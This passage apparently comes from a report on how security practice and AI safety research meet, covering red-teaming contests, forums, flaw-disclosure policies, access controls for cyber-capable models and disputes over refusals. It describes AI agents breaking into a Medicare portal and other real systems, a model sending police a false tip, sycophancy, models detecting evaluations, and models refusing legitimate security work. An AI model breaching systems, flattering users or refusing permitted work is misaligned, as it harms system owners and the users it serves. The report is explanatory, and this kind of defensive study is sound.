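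The sharpest criticism came from the organisers themselves. In February 2025, DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* ran a chapter entitled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) noted that it appeared just as political leaders and AI executives were gathering in Paris to discuss AI safety. Cattell, who had helped run both contests, wrote in the chapter that when governments tell companies to "red team" a model, they mostly mean "evaluate" it. Evaluations look for problems that someone has already thought of, whereas red teaming is supposed to find new ones. Outsiders also can't properly test a model if nobody has said what it is for.

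Cattell proposed that developers first state a model's uses and restrictions in a standard form, then invite reports of flaws year-round, as software companies do for vulnerabilities. Each report would have to include statistics. He also told security practitioners that the goal is to make breaking a model "expensive and short lived", because nobody can make it impossible. Cattell concedes a good deal to machine learning researchers, who usually measure how often a model fails, but he keeps the security practitioners' demand that outsiders be free to look for failures the developer missed.

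### SaTML 2024: every defence fails

Researchers from ETH Zurich, the German security centre CISPA, Microsoft and elsewhere ran a contest for SaTML 2024, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then attacked one another's defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results.

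Each team could give the model extra instructions and add two filters, one written in ordinary code and one that used a language model. The organisers also tested whether the defended model could still do unrelated tasks, and 44 of the 72 defences passed. The attackers could practise freely against each defence before a scored round with a limited number of tries.

Of the 163 teams that registered, 65 took part in the attack and 35 extracted at least one secret. The teams held 137,063 conversations, and 5,461 (4 percent) succeeded. Yet each of the 44 defences was broken at least once. As with the large prompt injection contest that He and Zharmagambetov described, a machine learning researcher and a security practitioner could draw opposite conclusions from these results.

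The contest also gave some evidence that attackers and defenders learn from each other. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that teams often guessed correctly that their rivals' defences resembled their own. Conversations with four or more messages from the attacker made up 15 percent of successful attacks but only about 6 percent of failed ones, so a test that allows a single message can make a model look safer than it is.

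The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now very old, so the success rate is weak evidence about current systems. The organisers published the conversations and the contest software for others to reuse, and these have more lasting value.

### Public exercises run with governments

Humane Intelligence later ran exercises with public bodies. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three of them, all from late 2024, in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They wanted to answer two criticisms of current practice. One is that companies' internal red teams miss harms because the testers are too alike, know too much about what they are testing or rely on the developer's categories of harm. The other is that general lists of harms don't fit particular places and uses.

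| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot with NIST, the US standards institute | 457 enrolled; open to any adult US resident | Whether a meal planner would give harmful advice, a travel adviser would make errors and a film guide would reveal spoilers |
| CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security | Chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | Office software from four developers, against six categories of risk |
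| Singapore's challenge, with its media regulator IMDA | People from nine countries | Bias in nine languages |

The CAMLIS exercise came closest to joining the two communities. It took place at a security conference, but the testers came from many backgrounds, and they judged the list of risks as well as the software. An unnamed US government partner helped run the exercise.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and that most countries could hold them. Their paper concentrates on how they designed the exercises and gives no success rates that would let a reader compare these testers with a company's own team. It does report that the Singapore exercise produced data for building new tests, which the country's government is pursuing. Spoilers are a good example of a flaw that depends entirely on what a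 product is for, though they may seem a trivial subject for a national exercise.

### The AI Security Forum and the bootcamps

AI safety researchers also organised their own meetings around DEF CON. On 10 August 2023, just before the first contest, some of them held a half-day "Existential InfoSec Forum" a short walk away. AI Security Forum's *X-InfoSec Forum '23* (2023) describes the forum's purpose as strengthening the group of security practitioners who work to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

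By 2024 the event had become the AI Security Forum and lasted a full day. One of the organisers was Jeffrey Ladish, who had urged effective altruists to take up information security two years earlier. Although the name no longer included "existential", *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* (2024), the organisers' invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, still argued that securing the most powerful AI systems was necessary to prevent a global catastrophe and that the work might not be finished in time.

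Organisers planned the 2025 AI Security Forum for about 200 people and held it at a casino hotel on 7 August, alongside DEF CON. Its programme included Anthropic's security chief, a DARPA manager, hackers who build AI agents and researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AI Security Forum, 2025). Many of the talks covered protecting model weights from theft, where the two communities have much the same goals.

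The two sides were further apart on AI agents. Joshua Saxe, then head of AI security at Meta, compared securing agents with fighting malware. He argued that the security industry never fully solved malware but combined many partial solutions until the risk was acceptable, and that the same approach could work for agents. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, spoke about agents that might conspire against the company that built them. He wrote in his abstract that this problem differs in its basic structure from today's most important security problems and will need new solutions. Both discussed an AI system with access to sensitive information, but Saxe worried mainly about hostile data from outside, while Shlegeris worried mainly about the agent itself.

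The forum has spread to other cities. At a 2025 meeting in Paris, Yoshua Bengio warned that AI systems that seek power and try to preserve themselves could escape human control, according to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), a write-up from the research group FAR.AI. An invitation-only version took place in Washington on 18 June 2026. The DC AI Security Forum (2026) lists the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Palisade Research and the security company CrowdStrike among its past participants. A closed meeting can bring together people who wouldn't speak openly in front of an audience, but it does little for practitioners who have never heard of AI safety, such as a security analyst at a bank.

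Training programmes may reach people at an earlier stage. The AI Security Bootcamp (2025) spent four weeks in London teaching AI safety researchers and engineers about cryptography, networks and attacks on machine learning. In April 2026, its organisers ran a seven-day course in Singapore to teach experienced security professionals about protecting the most advanced AI systems. The organisers said that existing training concentrates on jailbreaks and prompt injection and leaves out wider threats. Both courses were free to the people accepted. The University of Warwick's *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* (2026) advertises eight weeks for £3,000, which might deter curious individuals without an employer to pay for them.

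### Shared programmes in 2026

In 2026, established institutions began to put the two subjects on one programme. The US National Academies opened a public meeting, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), on 20 April, with panels followed by open discussion. In June, Stanford University held the first of a planned annual series of conferences for academics and companies, described in Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026). Most of the programme covered attacks and defences, but the last morning included a session called "Safety". In that session, the data company Snowflake gave a talk on restricting a coding agent, followed immediately by two MATS researchers who had found that language models often detect when they are being evaluated.

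DEF CON's own programme mixed the two fields less. AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026) announced a panel for 7 August on how to release models that help attackers as well as defenders. The panellists were Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security; and Bruce Schneier. All three made their names in security and none came from alignment research, although AI safety researchers have argued for years about when to release such models.

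It is hard to show that any of these meetings changed who gets hired. The bootcamps recruit people who already want to move between the fields, so a graduate who later takes such a job might have done so anyway. Clinton and Shlegeris appear repeatedly on the programmes partly because few people are well known in both communities. A better sign of change would be an AI company hiring a forensic investigator it met at one of these events, or a bank's security team starting to test its chatbot for bad advice as well as leaks.

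## When and to whom a flaw is disclosed

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. After decades of argument, most security practitioners now tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. AI safety researchers have borrowed this practice and its vocabulary, but many flaws in AI models lack the features that made the practice work for software.

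### From secrecy to deadlines

Bruce Schneier recalls in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that when software companies kept flaws secret, customers bought flawed products believing they were secure. The hackers who posted details on Bugtraq were practising full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once. Schneier defended this approach in 2007 in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, arguing that secrecy makes sense only if hackers can't find a flaw on their own and companies will pay to fix problems the public hasn't heard of.

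Full disclosure also gives criminals the details before users can protect themselves. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade and let each maker decide when the details could be published. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

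Project Zero now gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install the fix first. A maker that is nearly ready can get another 14 days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is only seven days. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the extra 14 days. The team published the other 60 without a fix. It argues that this rarely helps attackers much, because each report usually describes only one of several flaws that an attack would need.

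These figures come from the team that designed the policy, but the contrast with Google's earlier experience is hard to dismiss. In July 2025 the team also began publicly naming the product affected by each flaw within about a week of reporting it (Willis, 2025). It gives no technical details at that stage. The 90-day limit still applies. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with deadlines on 28 January 2027.

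*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

### Four premises and three hard cases

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline depends on four premises:

- Somebody is responsible for the product and able to change it.
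- A fix exists, and it can reach the people who need it within weeks or months.
- The finder knows something that most attackers don't, so a period of silence protects users.
- The prospect of publication makes the maker act.

The hospital website that lets any patient open any file satisfies all four conditions. A programmer can add the missing check in an afternoon, the fix takes effect for everyone at once, few outsiders have noticed the flaw, and the hospital would very much want to avoid news coverage of it.

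For disclosure, a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot is fairly similar to a conventional software flaw, because one company controls every copy of the model and can change it overnight. Cattell and his co-authors note that researchers who used a related kind of attack to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

The weakest premise here is that the company can fix the flaw, because training a model against one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. A deadline might even encourage the company to block a single phrase just before publication. If the jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has to tell all of them, and any of them could leak it. Secrecy protects nobody once a jailbreak is on social media, but one that reliably extracts weapons advice from many models may be rare enough to keep secret.

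Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, fits much less well. Suppose a researcher finds that the hospital's assistant agrees with patients who want to stop taking their medicine. The developer is responsible for the model but may not know how to remove the tendency. Any patient could run into the problem, and attackers gain little from knowing about it. If the researcher stayed silent for 90 days, patients would go on trusting the assistant, whereas a warning would let them and the hospital take care. The prospect of bad publicity might well make the developer act, but that is a reason to publish immediately. A short delay makes more sense if a recent update caused the problem and the developer could restore the previous version within days.

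For a model that anyone can download, when and to whom to disclose a flaw depends on whom the flaw endangers. If instructions hidden in an email can hijack the model, the person running it is the victim and wants a repair. The developer can release a better version, much as a software company would, but nobody can force users to install it, and other people's modified versions may keep the flaw.

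A jailbreak of the same model differs because the person running the model may be the attacker. A fraudster who has downloaded a model with weak safeguards will keep it. No later version can repair that copy, so a deadline achieves nothing, and a published jailbreak stays useful for as long as people have the file. The finder can still announce that the safeguards fail without saying how, which would warn anyone deciding whether to release a similar model.

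### Why publishing helps defenders less in AI

AI researchers had already argued about disclosure in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from security. Critics also used arguments from security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, reasoning that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, and one of them objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

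In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn both sides against relying on this comparison. They ask how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders can each do. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or can't use it. They gain most if they have the skill to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if a good defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

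By this test, publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well find them even if nobody publishes them.

Mechanical locks are a contrasting case. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace master-key systems by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had done what his own field expected.

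Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often resembles the locks because it exploits how people live and work. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. A software patch cannot change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Software might detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging real voices as fake, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

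They tentatively conclude that publication would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Every researcher could use that excuse, so they argue that each should ask what the whole field should do.

Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science. It also concerns publishing AI research and models, whereas a flaw report describes a weakness in an existing system. The same test still helps with flaw reports. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is closer to a software flaw because the company can change every copy, while a jailbreak of a downloadable model is closer to Blaze's locks. The test gives little reason to keep sycophancy secret, because attackers would gain so little from knowing about it.

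### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and his co-authors want a version of coordinated disclosure designed for machine learning. It would cover any flaw in the broad sense that DEF CON's 2024 contest used. Their example is a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. Its maker may learn nothing useful from a report of one miss, or even thousands, but a report of an easy way to get around the filter is valuable. Some failures are unacceptable even once, and somebody has to decide which ones.

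Their proposal would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a model card, a document that states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems it will not fix in the next year.
2. A user who finds a flaw submits examples and explains how they contradict the card.
3. The developer accepts the report, asks for more data or rejects it.
4. The user can appeal against a rejection to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data.
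5. Software stores the examples from accepted reports and repeats the test on later versions, in case the flaw comes back.

Suppose the card for the hospital's assistant sets a limit of one missed urgent email in a hundred, and a nurse reports 20 misses. The assistant is within the limit if there were 2,000 urgent emails, but if there were 400, it is missing 5 percent, five times the limit. The nurse may have counted only the misses, so the developer could reasonably ask for the total. But the developer may be the only one who knows the total, which is why Cattell and his co-authors don't want the developer to have the final say.

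This is a larger role for outsiders than most software makers accept. When a maker tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment. Cattell and his co-authors think this approach works less well for a disputed claim of bias. A misleading set of examples could damage trust in a sound system, and a developer could use statistical objections to dismiss a real problem.

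Developers could avoid reports by promising very little about their models. Cattell and his co-authors note that the company Mistral released a model for others to build on, with a sparse model card that excluded many possible flaws. They propose a "common use" rule. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, flaws in that use become reportable even if the developer never mentioned it. The proposal does not say how many users are enough, and developers would still have to agree to the panel.

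Finders also have trouble working out where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven questions to 53. Many AI researchers didn't know the forms existed, which Longpre and colleagues think is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media. Longpre had already argued in 2025 that flaw reporting needed common standards.

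The team built a single form, FLARE-AI, with six required questions. It accepts vulnerabilities, behavioural flaws and incidents, and can send one report to several developers and registries at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would sort reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

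By default, Project Zero does not share unpublished reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. This policy suits a flaw in one company's product better than a jailbreak that works on five companies' models, since telling only one of those companies would leave users of the other four exposed.

Some evidence is also legally risky for the finder to hold. A tester who gets a model to produce sexual images of children may break the law by possessing them, whatever the motive. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this.

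### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit AI evaluator issued on 27 August 2026, has different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Transluce treats a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
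- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

The category includes ordinary software vulnerabilities and the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, a "small minority" such as universal jailbreaks or failures that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before anyone else. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. The limit is a month shorter than Project Zero's. One common reason for delay, giving users time to install a patch, doesn't apply to hosted models.

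Behavioural flaws include sycophancy, manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of children, so the distinction isn't about severity. For each flaw, Transluce decides whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If the hospital's assistant flatters patients into skipping their medicine, all three could favour publishing immediately.

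Transluce's third condition for a security vulnerability differs from normal security usage. Practitioners called Spectre a vulnerability even though nobody could fully repair the affected processors. The condition makes sense as a rule about timing, since there is less reason to give a developer time for a repair that doesn't exist. But it is hard to reconcile with the policy's own example of universal jailbreaks, which developers can often suppress but can't be sure of removing.

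The case-by-case rule also makes the policy less predictable. Project Zero credits much of its success to enforcing deadlines consistently, because software makers know that pleading for more time won't help. Under Transluce's policy, a developer could argue that its flaw deserves more time. But some discretion is hard to avoid, because a fixed deadline for an unsolved scientific problem would pass without a fix.

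Transluce makes several exceptions to its rules. It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, especially when the flaw is in a downloadable model that nobody can patch. It may also keep some attack prompts secret for later testing, for a reason machine learning researchers will recognise. If the developer trains its model on every published example, the model may pass all of them and still have the flaw.

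Under Transluce's policy, developers that offer testers no safe harbour, or have a record of retaliating against them, may get no advance warning. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers. But Transluce sometimes signs confidentiality agreements to get special access, and these may prevent it from following the policy.

### When anyone can find the flaw

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (June 2026), the programmer Filippo Valsorda argued that the premise that knowledge of flaws is scarce no longer holds, even for software. Valsorda once led the security team for Google's programming language Go. He used to tell new colleagues that they could ignore most feedback from the public but owed vulnerability reporters a prompt reply and credit, because the reporters were offering a rare insight and keeping it quiet until the team had a fix.

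Valsorda writes that language models are now as good at finding flaws as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can both run them. Keeping a flaw secret therefore delays attackers much less than it used to. The hard part is working out which of the many suspected flaws are real, and a stranger's report rarely helps with that. The maintainers of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, had just announced that they would stop taking vulnerability reports for a month. Valsorda first thought they had gone too far, but while writing the essay he found no argument against their decision.

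Valsorda's argument extends Project Zero's reasoning. The team introduced deadlines partly because attackers were finding many of the same flaws as its researchers. If attackers now find nearly all of them, even 90 days may be too long. Valsorda conceded that not quite "anyone" could run the best models in June, but he expected freely available ones to catch up within one to three months.

Confidentiality may still matter more than Valsorda suggests. He thinks attackers also struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms. If he is right, publishing a confirmed report before the fix would show them that the flaw is real. He is also writing mainly about open-source software, whose code anyone can feed to a model. An outsider can probe a hospital's private booking system but can't read its code, so a flaw there may stay secret for longer.

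The result of disclosing a flaw in an AI model depends on whether the flaw can be repaired. Automated attackers such as Kurakin's teams of agents can find ways around safeguards without published instructions, which weakens the case for secrecy. But a published jailbreak would still help people who lack the skill or money to run such agents. Software maintainers can respond to more discoveries by fixing flaws faster, but nobody can do that for a downloaded model.

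### Legal exposure

Finders also have to worry about retaliation from the maker. Valsorda recalls that companies once responded to well-meaning researchers with legal threats or prosecution, and that they promised to stop as part of the bargain behind coordinated disclosure. He dislikes the older name "responsible disclosure" because he finds it morally loaded. He thinks nobody who reports a flaw in open-source software in 2026 fears prosecution.

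People who test commercial AI models are in a weaker position than security researchers, who can often attack a copy of a program on their own computers. Someone testing a hosted chatbot has to send the attacks to the company's servers. These requests may look just like a criminal's to the company, which can close the tester's account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits, provided the researchers follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account bans. The proposal would deny companies sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time. Its supporters argue that companies could still act against real misuse, because anyone who broke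 the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection. Because that judgement would come afterwards, testers could not be completely sure of protection while doing the work.

New AI laws do little to settle the matter. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, an advocacy project for security researchers, examined ten measures, four of them already law, in seven US states. All ten regulate large AI developers. None creates offences or liability for researchers, but none offers them a safe harbour.

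Disclose.io expects the laws to indirectly affect people who use AI to look for flaws. The laws require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. A developer that has to document how it limits this risk has one more reason to have its model refuse ambiguous requests, even from someone with permission to test the system. Michigan's bill, for instance, covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't distinguish tests the owner agreed to.

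A good objection to this is that the bills that name cyberattacks apply only to disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io agrees that, read literally, the bills don't cover ordinary research, but replies that companies will restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. It labels this an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing requests involving such abilities before anyone drafted the bills.

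Connecticut's law comes closest to what Disclose.io wants, because it defines a cyberattack as access without permission or beyond the permission given, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack. But unlike a safe harbour, the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse.

### Telling people about incidents

An incident is more urgent to disclose than a flaw because it has already happened and the people affected may need to act. Rules on data breaches therefore set much shorter deadlines than 90 days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it learns of a breach of personal data to notify the regulator. Such rules usually bind the organisation that held the data, because lawmakers don't expect intruders to report themselves, but when an AI company's own agent breaks in, the company may be the only one that knows.

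On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs, and emailed the agency in charge, Services Australia, on 10 September. The team wrote that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

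A month after the Medicare break-in, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The police said the tip went to spam and never reached detectives.

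| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company discovered it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company told the authority | 10 September, at least 29 days after discovery | 7 October, 9 days after discovery |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The totals are almost the same, but Anthropic reported its incident much sooner after discovering it. Neither company met the 72-hour standard, though it probably did not apply to either. OpenAI's delay is long by the standards of vulnerability disclosure. Google gives makers seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, whereas Services Australia did not hear for at least 29 days about a flaw that an agent had already used.

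Officials in both countries complained. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the break-ins and for the company's response to them.

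Most of the delay in Philadelphia, and probably in Australia, came before the companies knew what had happened. A disclosure deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened that part of the delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an even longer gap. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, but missed one from January. It found that case in August, while preparing records for METR, after the evidence had been in its files for seven months. It then widened the search to about 481 million records.

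OpenAI also reported the Medicare incident as if it were an ordinary vulnerability, describing a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Services Australia handled the message accordingly. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check and spent several more days confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused some of the delay. OpenAI might have saved much of that time by calling Services Australia's head of security and saying that a break-in had already happened.

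When an AI agent breaks into a system through a flaw, its developer has to explain the model's behaviour without exposing the victim to further attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gives less detail than it otherwise would have. Anthropic had already notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Security practitioners would consider it normal to withhold details while a website still needs repair, but the omissions leave AI safety researchers with less evidence about why Claude acted as it did.

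## Who should have access to AI that can find and exploit vulnerabilities

In 1997 the hacker magazine Phrack published Nmap, a program that lists the computers on a network and the services each one offers. Both a hospital's administrator and a ransomware gang can use it to learn that an old X-ray machine at the hospital has a control page open to the internet. Nmap is dual-use, meaning it serves both attack and defence, and anyone can still download it for free.

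Security practitioners have usually published tools for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities so that defenders can test themselves. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how one person writes about a technique, another builds a tool for it, and a third works out how to detect it. Beginners learn the trade from the results. Practitioners argue about how much this helps criminals, and the IBM article suggests they may slowly be becoming less willing to share everything.

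AI safety researchers have more often favoured holding a dangerous capability back or releasing it in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the largest version about nine months after the smallest. Anthropic was stricter in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

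The custom of publishing security tools may not suit a model like Mythos. Someone who runs Nmap still needs skill to break in, but Mythos supplies much of that skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers gain most from knowledge they can use but could not have discovered themselves.

Nearly 150 security leaders nevertheless signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse its June 2026 decision to restrict access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the publicly released Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept, small working exploits that security teams often use to understand and fix a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that the prompts supported defensive work and that any fix would make the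 model less useful to defenders. Anthropic had argued that no company can prevent all jailbreaks, so it tries to make them "either narrow ... or very expensive to produce".

### Vetting, refusals and monitoring

AI companies now train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that block suspicious ones, and watch for abuse so they can close accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI also let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

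Antipov (2026) describes two schemes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab that draws on a July 2026 TechCrunch report. People approved under either scheme get fewer automatic refusals, but the companies still prohibit plainly malicious work. OpenAI's scheme covers finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. Riskier work, such as developing exploits under controlled conditions, needs a higher level of approval. The level depends on the applicant's identity, employer and type of work, and on how well they protect their account.

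These controls depend on the developer running the model itself. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, it can no longer monitor the model's users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

### Refusals of legitimate work

A hospital engineer who wants an exploit to check a security fix may write almost the same request as a thief who wants one to steal records. The model usually can't verify which of them is asking. If it refuses both, the engineer loses a useful test. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechCrunch that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A suspected vulnerability may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration.

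In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer ./techtipsy complains that Anthropic's safeguards stopped its coding agent while it was checking his own product. The agent had already found a security flaw that needed a one-line fix. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to show identification, give up any special limits on how long Anthropic kept his data, and wait several business days with no guarantee of approval. He switched to GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

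Hugging Face had the same problem in an emergency. Its staff had 17,600 logs to examine while investigating the July 2026 intrusion, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). They asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attackers' commands and exploits, but the models largely refused. Hugging Face's engineers wrote that the guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". They moved the work to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business, and that most organisations lack that expertise.

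Other practitioners complain that, even for vetted users, the same request may get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on the third. An employee at a maker of smartphone components said that a model stopped helping as soon as it recognised a security task. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese models. But some researchers aren't much bothered by the filters, because they look for vulnerabilities themselves and use AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools.

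Vetting wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said that his colleagues do most of their vulnerability research and exploit development on local systems. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, and sending it to an AI company risks a leak. Crowdfense buys exploits, so it also shows how hard it can be for an AI company to decide who counts as a defender.

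Anthropic says vetting lets it block ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use abilities. OpenAI similarly defends basing access on what it knows about the user. Most of the researchers in Antipov's account accept some limits but want wider access for vetted teams, clearer rules about what is allowed, and action against specific abuses instead of bans on whole categories of request.

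These accounts show that models refuse legitimate work, but not how often. Some of the people complaining have a commercial interest, such as selling security products that switch to another model after a refusal. Cisco Talos advises security teams to start measuring their own refusal rates, which would make the dispute easier to judge.

### Saxe's argument against restriction

Joshua Saxe, who compared securing AI agents with fighting malware at the 2025 AI Security Forum, thinks that restriction mostly hurts defenders. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe had already warned that guardrails and similar measures also affect how freely startups and independent researchers can work on defence. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, sets out the full argument. It has five main steps:

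1. **The capability serves both sides.** Attackers can use a model to find flaws, but defenders can use it to find and fix them first. The outcome depends on who adopts it, how well and how fast.
2. **Defenders have more resources.** They outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release.
3. **Defenders have more to gain.** Skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.
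4. **Attackers have alternatives.** Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, where companies can monitor and block them.
5. **Restriction therefore falls mainly on defenders.** Companies should make the best closed models widely available, monitor how people use them and respond quickly to abuse.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He fears that most AI in democracies could run on models that China indirectly controls, and that those models would execute commands on important servers. He accepts that these releases would help some attackers but considers this the smaller risk.

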